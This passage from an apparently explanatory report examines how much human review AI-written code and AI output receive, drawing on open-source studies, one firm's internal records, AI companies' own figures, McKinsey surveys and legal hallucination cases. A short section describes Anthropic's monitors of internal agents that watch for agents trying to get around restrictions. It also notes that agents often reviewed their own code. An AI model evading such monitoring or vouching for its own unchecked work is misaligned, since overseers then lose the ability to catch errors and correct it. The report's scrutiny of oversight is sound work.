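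Bodkin and colleagues' data show a similar pattern in the 332 repositories that were active throughout their study. Among pull requests with no trace of AI, excluding those from the very high-volume accounts, the share with a human review rose from about 78% in early 2024 to 82% in June 2026. Over the same period, reviewers' inline comments fell from about 4.0 to 2.1 per thousand changed lines. In June 2026, 75% of pull requests with a trace of AI had a human review, and reviewers left 1.5 inline comments per thousand changed lines.

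Reviewers' comments also became sparser on code with no trace of AI, so reviewers getting used to agents can't be the whole explanation. One likely cause is the growing amount of code. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Unless the time reviewers spent grew as quickly, they had less time for each line.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

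One large study suggests that people review code more closely when an agent wrote it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. When a person began the review, conversations were 11.8% longer for agents' code than for people's code.

The difference is about 0.2 comments per conversation, because conversations about people's code averaged only 1.76 comments. It also comes from a small part of the data, since only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) began with a person reviewing an agent's code.

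About two-thirds of these conversations continued past the reviewer's opening comments, counting the agent's own replies. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent said it would create one, then explained that it couldn't. Exchanges like this take up reviewers' time but aren't evidence that reviewers read the code more closely.

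The study also leaves out reviewers who approved a pull request without commenting on any line. If reviewers approved most of an agent's pull requests this way and argued at length about the rest, the average conversation would get longer even though the average pull request got less attention.

### Whether more errors get through

Mistakes found after a merge are more direct evidence of how well review works. *Who Finishes the Job?* looked for later pull requests that repaired merged ones within 30 days. It first selected fixes that changed at least one of the same files, then used a Claude model to judge whether each one repaired a fault in the original change. A person checked 60 of the pairs that the model had labelled as repairs and found that 54 were correct.

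Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% needed such a repair. Over a period covering both groups, the rates were 3.7% for agents' pull requests and 2.3% for people's. Within the same repositories, agents' changes were about 1.6 times as likely to need one, though the uncertainty is large. The true rates are probably higher for both groups, because the method misses repairs made after 30 days or in other files.

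These figures don't show that weak review was the cause, since the agents may have made more mistakes to begin with. The researchers also compared agents' pull requests that later needed a repair with those that didn't, and the results point in opposite directions:

- **Across all repositories**, those that needed a repair had received slightly less review.
- **Within a repository**, those with more review activity were *more* likely to need a repair. Ten times as much activity went with 2.4 times the odds.

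The first result could arise if some projects review little and also repair things quickly. Difficulty could explain the second, since a rewrite of a login system attracts more discussion than a corrected typo and is also more likely to contain a fault. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if the same change had received a closer review. The count also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which may be most common in code that few people read.

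### Whether AI reviewers can replace people

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that more than 12,000 organisations run its AI reviewer automatically on every pull request. GitHub sells the tool, and the figure measures how widely organisations use it but not how well it works.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* found that pull requests reviewed only by AI were merged less often, and it attributes part of the difference to unhelpful comments. The researchers examined 98 such pull requests that developers had closed without merging. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the AI's comments concerned an important problem, such as a crash or a security hole.

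This is weak evidence that poor comments caused developers to abandon the changes, because the researchers didn't assess the comments on merged pull requests. Those comments may have been just as unhelpful. The researchers also used keywords to identify important comments, which could miss a plainly worded warning such as "this shows last month's total". And a low merge rate doesn't necessarily mean a reviewer is doing badly, since reviewers should stop bad changes.

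Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of the replacement code that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of what AI reviewers suggested. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about 14,500 from each group. The AI suggestions also came from a much shorter period, because the researchers counted them only from when the tools could work as agents, which for Copilot was May 2025.

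Developers also had to sort through more than 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't use. The researchers read a sample of 383 that had received a reply. Of these, 29% were wrong and 16% were unnecessary. In another 24% of cases, the developer fixed the code in a different way, so the AI may well have found a real problem.

AI reviewers also look for different things than human reviewers do. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments reported a defect or proposed an improvement. When people reviewed other people's code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. An AI reviewer that only looks for faults in the code may miss that the change itself was a bad idea.

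An AI reviewer may also miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an AI reviewed an agent's code, the same agent wrote and reviewed it.

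## Delegation and review inside individual companies

A company's own records can link facts that are separate in public data, such as which developers use AI, how much they use it, and who reviews their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a software firm that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

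Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures on how much of their own work AI does, but most of these figures contain little information about how much of that work people check.

### The firm and its records

The firm sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a target of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The firm paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them.

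He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding pull requests by bots. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Because the data are private, other researchers can't repeat the analysis.

The firm had two records of AI use: the logs of its coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, which record each developer's usage, and a "created-by-ai" label on individual pull requests. The researchers don't know how the firm attaches this label, and the two records are sometimes inconsistent. Of the 113 developers who had never used AI according to the logs, 36 had opened at least one labelled pull request, perhaps with a tool that the logs didn't cover.

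The label also doesn't show how much of a change AI wrote. A developer who wrote a feature by hand and had AI add the tests might use the same label as one who left the whole job to an agent. The 90% is therefore the share of pull requests in which the firm credited AI, and AI may have written more or less than 90% of the code.

### Comparing developers with their own past

He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and it is "staggered" because people start at different times. Comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect, because developers who took up AI early were already opening far more pull requests than their coworkers.

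Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while the colleagues' numbers rise by 10%. The method credits AI with the remaining 18%, since 1.30 ÷ 1.10 is about 1.18. The researchers' more cautious model applies the same idea to everyone at once:

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the month + *a* × (1 if using AI, otherwise 0) + *b* × log(1 + AI-written lines up to last month)

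Here *a* is the immediate change when someone starts using AI, and *b* is the further gain as they use it more. The estimate for *a* was 0.11, or about 12% more pull requests, because e^0.11 is roughly 1.12. Including *b*, the model predicts 1.46 times as many pull requests at April 2026 levels of AI use. The actual increase was larger, from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer per month, but it also includes the effects of other changes at the firm.

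The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and someone who writes more code for any reason will also have more AI-written lines. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect, and one of those estimates could be due to chance.

Pull requests got longer, so developers do not appear to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median length rose from 35 changed lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Reviewers therefore had more pull requests to read, and a typical one took longer.

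### Less human review per pull request, but more in total

The researchers had no comparison group for the firm's overall review rates, so they only describe how the rates changed. The last column of the table applies those rates to a hypothetical firm whose pull requests grow from 1,000 to 3,100 a month, matching the real firm's 3.1-fold increase from early 2025 to April 2026.

| Pull requests that had | Earlier | April 2026 | Invented firm |
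|---|---|---|---|
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% | 390 → 650 |
| Only human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% | 500 → 1,550 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 110 → 990 |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% | 190 → 2,600 |

The first three rows add up to all pull requests, apart from rounding, and the last row overlaps with them. In the invented firm, the number of pull requests without a human review rises ninefold because their share and the total both roughly triple. People also review more pull requests than before, about 2,110 a month (68% of 3,100) instead of 890. Human review coverage fell because the amount of code grew faster than the amount of reviewing.

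The number of people who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold. He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled, which matches the growth in all pull requests divided by the growth in reviewers. That calculation includes pull requests that no person reviewed. In the invented firm, the number of pull requests each person reviewed would grow about 1.6-fold.

Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the study, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had no time for more than three careful reviews a month, or the AI tool that was by then reviewing most pull requests may have made the comments they would otherwise have written. A reviewer who agrees with the AI's comments and sees that the author has dealt with them has little to add.

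Review coverage at this firm seems to have fallen for code written with and without AI. Among pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging or closing. Similarly, in public projects that both agents and people contribute to, the rates of human review for the two kinds of code were nearly equal.

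Some of the fall was deliberate. Late in the study, the firm began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A help-page correction that a manager judged too low-risk to need a reviewer would count towards the 32%, but so would a change to the billing system that a colleague never got round to reading.

Automatic approval also made human review look faster than it was. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The same threshold for all merged pull requests recovered because fewer of them went through a full human review.

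The researchers' main measures of review show how much AI-written code was read by someone other than the developer who opened the pull request, but leave out any checks that developer made beforehand.

### What the flat revert rate shows

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, whereas they should have become more common if reviewers had begun to let through many more bad changes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it does make a large increase in obviously broken code unlikely.

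But even if the revert rate stays flat, the number of reverts grows with the number of pull requests. If 1% of pull requests are reverts, a firm that goes from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 goes from 10 reverts to 31. This matters to customers because they are affected by the number of faults, whatever share of the firm's output those faults make up. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026's level of AI use, there were 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as there would have been without AI, and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

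If AI makes corrections easy to write, developers may also fix faulty changes that they once would have reverted. Bug fixes per developer rose by an estimated factor of 2.6, more than other kinds of work. Some of these fixes may have repaired new faults in AI-written code, and others may have repaired old ones that nobody had had time for.

The researchers checked whether developers soon had to fix their own AI-written code. A pull request's author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of the merge if the pull request was AI-labelled than if it was unlabelled, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. People who had just used AI were busier in general, and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance.

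This test couldn't connect a fix to the code it repaired, so it would miss a fault that a colleague fixed and could count a fix to an unrelated page. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that agents' changes in public projects needed repairs more often than people's. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the projects and methods were so different.

Both measures also depend on someone noticing the fault. A mistake that crashes the login page will lead to a revert within the hour, whether or not anyone reviewed the code. A report that leaves out customers with two addresses may go unnoticed for a year, and perhaps only a careful reader of the code was likely to spot the error. Reverts are therefore least useful for finding the errors that most need human review. They also can't show whether the remaining developers understand the code well enough to change it later.

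The automated reviewers may have replaced people successfully, in which case we would expect a flat revert rate. The firm could test this by having people fully review a random sample of pull requests after the AI had approved them, and counting the serious faults they found.

### Why the firm isn't typical

Unlike most companies, the firm gave every engineer unlimited use of AI. Among developers who opened pull requests, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per person in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The firm also had many new projects. Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. A bank that maintains thirty-year-old software might therefore see a smaller rise in output and put less strain on its reviewers.

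The target itself may have affected review. The chief technology officer wanted to double the number of merged pull requests, so a reviewer who took time to question a colleague's change was holding that number down. The study describes no matching target for review. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for review coverage and depth, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human involvement.

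The researchers consider their productivity estimates an upper bound rather than an industry average. We can't assume that the fall in human review is also an upper bound. Review could fall further at a company with a less generous AI budget but no spare reviewers. It wouldn't fall at a company that requires a colleague's approval for every change, though reviewers there might approve more changes without reading them.

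### How AI companies count their own AI-written code

In April 2026, Google said that AI generated 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it. The 75% doesn't measure how closely they reviewed the code, since it would include code approved after two seconds as well as code read line by line.

Anthropic's figures for the share of its code written by AI vary with what the company counts. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%, while Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

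The 80% is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that Anthropic attributes to Claude in its records. Anthropic calls this figure conservative because the records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. But counting lines can exaggerate AI's contribution. If an engineer solves one problem in ten lines and Claude solves a similar one in forty, Claude has written 80% of the code but done half of the work. The 90% from He and colleagues is a share of pull requests, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 80%.

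Anthropic says its engineers direct and review Claude's code, but doesn't report what share of it a person reviews. It does say that human review has become a bottleneck, which is some evidence that people still review a good deal of code, since review wouldn't delay work if everyone skipped it. But this doesn't show that they review as closely as before. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If reviewing one engineer's daily output used to take a colleague 45 minutes, an equally careful review would now take six hours.

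A Claude reviewer also reads every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic tested this tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. These bugs had all got past the checks in place at the time, so the tool is a useful addition to human review. But the test is little evidence of whether Claude could replace human reviewers, because it included no bugs that people had caught before release and so couldn't measure how many of those Claude would have missed.

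Anthropic's main evidence that Claude's code works has a similar weakness. Over the past year, staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less often. A Claude model also judged that 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks succeeded in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without corrections. Both trends could result from better code, but also from staff checking less and therefore making fewer corrections. Engineers could distinguish between these explanations by re-examining a sample of the uncorrected work.

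### Work that Claude "leads"

Writing code is only part of developing an AI system. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and rated the work on Epoch AI's scale. Epoch AI had earlier divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI could automate each one.

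| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a general instruction | Supervise |
| 5 | All of it, from finding the problem to putting the solution into use | Nothing |

In August, Claude led 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so Claude was collaborating (level 3) on roughly two-thirds of it. The share of work Claude led is much smaller than the share of code it wrote. A researcher who chooses each experiment and has Claude write all the code would probably be at level 3.

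Supervision is part of the definition of level 4, so the 26% doesn't measure how much people supervise. The index could stay the same even if half of Anthropic's researchers stopped checking Claude's work. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run is slow, then uses its answer without looking at how it got there, nobody has supervised the work in any useful sense. It would still most likely be classed as work that Claude led under supervision, because a person found the problem and decided what to do with the answer, which rules out level 5.

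The ratings are hard to verify. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Slack messages are also an uneven record, since a researcher may announce that Claude solved a problem overnight without mentioning the two hours she spent testing the solution.

### Automated monitoring and human intervention

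The same Anthropic publication includes some figures on checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system examined every action before it took place, according to Mint, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examined the agents' activity afterwards, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

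Business Today puts the flagged share at one to two transcripts per thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The system therefore passed roughly one in every one to two million transcripts to people. This figure counts only the 50 cases that the safety monitoring brings to someone's attention. It doesn't measure how much of the agents' work people check, because the researchers and engineers who use the agents can read the results themselves.

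Anthropic's system monitors 100% of actions, but it looks for dangerous behaviour, such as an agent trying to get around a restriction. An agent that miscalculates an average has done nothing dangerous, so even a perfect monitor could let it continue. The 100% figure therefore doesn't measure how many results anyone has checked for mistakes, and nobody knows that number.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an update on its attempts to automate research. It reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also mentions the update.

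This figure is more informative than a definition that assumes supervision, because it counts something people did. It shows that agents often still needed help with long tasks. But it covers only successful tasks, so it omits cases where someone stepped in and the agent still failed, and cases where nobody noticed the agent going wrong. As with Claude Code users, intervening is also different from checking.

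### What outsiders have been able to verify

The AI companies produced all of these figures and chose the definitions. They also sell AI models or coding tools, so a high figure helps their marketing. The study by He and colleagues is more independent because outside researchers did the counting, though they too had to rely on the firm's label.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first detailed outside account of how AI is changing Anthropic's research. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help was a large part of the reason.

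METR's conclusion makes it more plausible that Claude does a substantial share of the work. It doesn't confirm the 26% or the 80%, because METR asked whether progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI. Faster progress also doesn't show how much of the work people checked, since careful review might slow research down or might speed it up by catching mistakes before anyone builds on them.

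Other researchers can't fully examine METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details could help other companies speed up.

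Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal systems and have them monitor measurements such as the index. If the evaluators can see the company's pull requests, they could calculate what share of Claude's merged code was reviewed by someone other than the engineer who requested it. To compare that figure directly with He and colleagues' 68%, they would have to count pull requests instead of lines.

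## What organisations require before AI output is used

When the consulting firm McKinsey asked people how much of their organisation's AI-generated content employees review before use, 27% said all of it and 30% said a fifth or less. These answers may reflect company rules, among other things, rather than actual checking, because some respondents may never have seen colleagues review AI output.

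| What an organisation may have | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A written AI policy | Staff may not paste customer data into a public chatbot | Whether anyone has to check the output |
| A rule that someone reviews output | A second person reads every AI-drafted letter before it goes out | Whether anyone does, and how closely |
| A named person responsible | The head of customer service answers for the letters | Whether she ever sees them |
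| Evidence that staff follow the rule | A log of who approved each letter and when | Whether the approver read it |

### The McKinsey question

McKinsey's *The state of AI* surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries online between July 16 and 31, 2024. McKinsey published the results more than seven months later, in March 2025. It put the review question to people whose organisations regularly used generative AI in at least one business function. The full report of the same name (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) gives the answers of 830 respondents, excluding those who said "don't know".

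| Share of outputs reviewed before use | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 30% |
| 21–40% | 13% |
| 41–60% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 9% |
| 81–99% | 10% |
| 100% | 27% |

The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. If we take the lowest and highest value in each band, respondents' organisations reviewed on average between 48% and 62% of their AI output. The reviewed share of all AI output could be very different, because this average counts heavy and light producers equally. The bottom band also combines organisations that review nothing with those that review one output in five.

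About 71% of the sample, or roughly 1,060 people, worked for organisations that regularly used generative AI, which suggests that about 230 of them answered "don't know". This estimate is approximate because McKinsey weights its percentages by each country's share of the world economy. Including them in the total would reduce the 27% to about 21%.

Many of those who gave a percentage were probably estimating. Fewer than one in five respondents said their organisations tracked defined performance measures for generative AI, and a company that doesn't track how well a tool works is unlikely to count how often people review its output. There will be exceptions, such as a law firm that records every sign-off but wouldn't call that a performance measure.

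McKinsey's two examples of review are an employee checking a chatbot's response before a customer sees it and an employee checking an AI-generated image before it goes into marketing materials. The chatbot example is odd because a customer in a live chat normally gets an answer within seconds, so a company with such a chatbot can hardly review all of its AI output. A manager at that company who was thinking of marketing images might still have answered 100%.

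People in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely than others to say their organisations review all AI output. They are often professionally responsible for their work, and they may use AI mostly for documents that a colleague would have read anyway.

### What the later surveys asked

McKinsey's two later editions don't report the share of output reviewed, so we can't tell from this series whether review has become more or less common since July 2024.

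The later editions cover rules instead. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) and asked whether their organisations had "defined processes to determine how and when model outputs need human validation". About 6% of respondents were "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and with "significant" value. Of these, 65% said yes, compared with 23% of the rest.

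Combining the two groups by size gives about 26%. This is close to the 27% from the year before, but the two figures could describe entirely different organisations. A bank that requires sign-off for AI-drafted loan letters but not for meeting notes has a defined process, but doesn't review everything. In a four-person design studio, the owner might check every AI image before a client sees it, without anyone having written that rule down.

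The gap between 65% and 23% doesn't show that validation rules make AI more profitable. Companies that earn more from AI may use it for riskier work and so need more rules. Respondents who think their company's AI programme is going well may also describe all of its procedures more favourably. In addition, only 109 respondents were high performers.

A general question about managing risk is a poor substitute for one about review. In the same survey, 54% of respondents said their organisations were working to mitigate inaccuracy, about twice the share with a defined process for human validation. Those without one may instead buy a better model, restrict AI to simple tasks or train their staff. In the 2024 survey, large organisations were much more likely than small ones to be managing cybersecurity and privacy risks, but no more likely to be addressing inaccuracy. A large company's AI policy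 may therefore be long but contain little about checking.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. The survey's item on human review now reads "We have determined how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". A company could say yes after deciding that almost no outputs need one.

By then, 40% of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The 2024 question would need new wording to cover agents, because it was about content that someone could read before use. An agent may also take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a customer's address, which a person has to approve beforehand or find out about afterwards.

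A rule about *when* to review may protect a company better than a rule to review everything, if it directs attention to the outputs that could do the most harm. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites Gullstrand Heander and colleagues, who worked with 17 practitioners to develop such a procedure for reviewing AI-written code. A company that follows one might carefully review only 15% of its output and so appear in McKinsey's bottom band.

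### Executives report the rule, employees report the habit

McKinsey broke down the answers to one question in the 2026 survey by seniority. Of the 1,490 people who answered it, all of whom use AI in their own roles, 44% were top executives such as chief executives or finance directors, 28% were other executives or senior managers, and 13% had no management role. If the 2024 respondents were similarly senior, most of those who estimated the share of output reviewed were well placed to know the policy but rarely saw the checking.

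Managers' answers about company policy and employees' answers about their own work are both useful, but only the employees' answers describe what happened. For example, a finance director who signed a policy requiring review can say in good faith that her company reviews all AI output, while an analyst there might remember forwarding three summaries unread that week.

Employees' own accounts give some reason to doubt the 27% figure. In Resume Now's survey, 40% of workers said they review AI output every time. If each member of a five-person team independently had a 40% chance of doing so, all five would do so in only about 1% of teams. The true share of fully reviewed teams must be higher, because colleagues share habits and rules, and one manager may check the work of all five. Even so, it would be surprising if more than a quarter of organisations, many of them large, reviewed everything.

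Survey questions about responsibility also tend to focus on an organisation's leaders. In 2024, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said the chief executive oversees AI governance, meaning the policies, processes and technology for using AI responsibly, and 17% said the board does. On average, respondents named two leaders. These answers don't identify who is responsible for a specific error, such as a wrong date in a letter.

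The people who set the rules for AI often work apart from those who use it. Singla and colleagues found that 57% of organisations managed AI risk and compliance entirely through a central team, while only 23% managed the introduction of AI into everyday work that way. A central compliance team can require reviews in every department, but it has to rely on the departments to report whether they happen.

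Holding people responsible for their work can affect how carefully they do it, though perhaps less when AI reviews it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites interviews and simulated code reviews by Alami and colleagues, who found that reviewing each other's code can make a whole team feel answerable for it. An AI reviewer weakens this shared responsibility because it can't itself be answerable to the team.

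### One manager and 200 summaries

Suppose an insurer has AI summarise 200 customer complaints a day. Its policy requires a manager to approve every summary, and the software releases each one to the claims staff only after she clicks a button. She spends ten seconds on each, or about 33 minutes a day.

This company has everything in the table at the start of the section: a written policy, a review rule, a named person and a log of 200 approvals for 200 summaries. Its compliance director could truthfully tell McKinsey that employees review 100% of the output.

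But at a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, the manager can read only 40 words in ten seconds. If a summary has 150 words and the original complaint has 600, reading both takes just over three minutes. Doing that for all 200 would take more than ten hours, so one person can't follow the rule if it requires reading both texts in full.

Her ten-second look still has some value, since she might notice a summary that is blank, in the wrong language or about a different customer. But she would probably miss that the customer had complained twice before, because she would have to open the original to find that out.

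She could spend the same half hour comparing ten randomly chosen summaries with the complaints. Review coverage would fall from 100% to 5%, and the company would drop from McKinsey's top band to its bottom one. Yet if one summary in twenty contained a serious error, and she caught every error in the summaries she compared, she would find at least one on about 40% of days and in 92% of five-day weeks. The company would soon learn roughly how often the AI gets complaints wrong, which it would never learn from the 200 quick approvals. But the other 190 summaries would go out unread each day, so this would be a bad rule for work where a single error could do great harm.

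To find out whether its present rule works, the insurer would need more than the number of approvals. It could check how much time passed between approvals, whether the manager opened any of the complaints, and how often she sent a summary back. It could also plant a few errors and see how many she catches.

### Rules for AI contributions to open-source projects

Open-source projects often publish both their rules and their code reviews, so outsiders can compare the two. In their survey of earlier research, Rahman and colleagues cite three 2026 studies of projects' policies on AI contributions, two by Hora, Robbes and their collaborators and one by Robles and German. The policies generally allow contributors to use AI but set three kinds of condition.

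| Condition | What a public record can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A statement that AI helped write the change | AI use that the contributor kept quiet about |
| Human involvement | A person's edits, comments and replies | Whether that person read all of the code |
| Accountability | Which account submitted the change and answered questions | Whether its owner understands the code well enough to repair it |

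A contributor seems to meet every condition if they have an agent write a fix, submit it without reading it and tick a box marked "I have reviewed this code". A careful contributor who forgets to mention using AI breaks the disclosure rule, even though her code may have been checked far more thoroughly.

According to Rahman and colleagues, Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich found that projects' adoption of such policies was associated with more disclosure of AI use and more extensive exchanges during review. The policies may well have caused both, because a contributor who has to declare AI use is more likely to do so, and a maintainer who reads the declaration may ask more questions.

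The link could also run the other way. Rahman and colleagues cite another study, by Afroz and colleagues, that links AI-generated contributions to heavier pressure on reviewers and defensive measures by projects. A project already arguing over a large number of AI contributions has a good reason to write a policy, and its reviews might have grown longer even without one. More discussion also doesn't necessarily mean closer checking, since some of it may be about whether the contributor filled in the form.

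Experiments could separate these explanations, but so far they disagree about whether knowing that AI wrote the code changes how people treat it:

- Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair code written by a language model. Telling them where it came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their results.
- Huang and colleagues showed 37 students pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine's slightly less often, but the study predates today's coding agents.
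- In Singh and colleagues' much larger experiment, the label had no clear effect on developers' decisions.

The tasks differed, so a label might prompt people to check more carefully without changing what they accept. Disclosure rules also inform reviewers without giving them more time to check.

Disclosure rules also affect the statistics on AI-written code, because researchers identify much of that code by the traces people leave. Suppose contributors use AI for 40 of every 100 pull requests in a project and mention it in 10. After the project introduces a disclosure rule, they mention it in 30. The measured amount of AI-written code triples, although contributors still use AI for 40 of every 100. If people reviewed all of the first 10 and half of the 20 newly disclosed ones, the measured review rate for AI-written code would fall from 100% to 67%, even though reviewers treated every pull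 request as before.

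## Checking in legal work

Lawyers have a duty to check what they file in court, whether or not their firm has an AI policy. Under US federal rules, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whichever tool produced the text, according to a guide by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The American Bar Association says that how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task.

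Law is useful for studying how people check AI output because people other than the AI's user also look for mistakes. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and an AI system may cite one that doesn't exist. The opposing lawyer or the judge may look it up, fail to find it, and expose the mistake publicly. A database of such incidents contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, but it can't show how often lawyers check AI output or how often they miss an error.

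### What surveys of lawyers measure

Survey estimates of AI use in law range from 25% to 96%, partly because the surveys ask different people different questions. In the ABA's 2024 technology survey of 512 lawyers in private practice, 30% were using AI, according to 2Civility, a website for the legal profession. *Task Force Surveys Legal Professionals on AI and Other Emerging Technology* (Rigley, 2025) reported that about 25% used generative AI in a survey by the Washington State Bar Association.

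Later figures are higher. ABA Journal's *AI usage among lawyers swells despite little governance and training* describes a 2026 survey by 8am, a business platform for professionals, in which nearly 70% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at a firm for the summer) said they used AI at work, up from 80%.

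In Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), 40% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI, up from 22%. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, surveyed more than 1,500 people in 27 countries, including lawyers, accountants and government staff. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Survey* (2025) put the previous year's figure for legal organisations alone at 26%.

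All of these figures measure only adoption. Many lawyers in the ABA survey were concerned about AI's accuracy, and 54% of firms in 8am's survey had no structured AI training, according to the D.C. Bar. These two results are more relevant to checking but don't measure it, because neither concern nor training determines whether a lawyer checks a draft before filing it.

### How a case enters the database

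Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, started the database in April 2025 because he had found little data on hallucinations, the false content that AI systems present as fact. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. Several things have to happen before a case appears there:

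1. AI produces false content, usually an invented citation.
2. Nobody removes it before filing.
3. The opponent, the judge or a clerk notices.
4. The court discusses the AI use in more than a passing reference, and finds or implies that someone relied on the false content.
5. Charlotin learns of the decision.

Charlotin says *AI Hallucination Cases* also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

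Many incidents probably never reach the last step. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that courts don't mention every hallucination they spot, and that most US court decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Yet about 720 of the 1,058 US cases in the database at the start of June 2026 were federal, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This suggests the database misses many state cases, although state and federal filings may differ in how often they cite case law.

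The count also differs between legal research services. As of the same week, Lexis had put warnings about suspected AI citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

### Who appears in it

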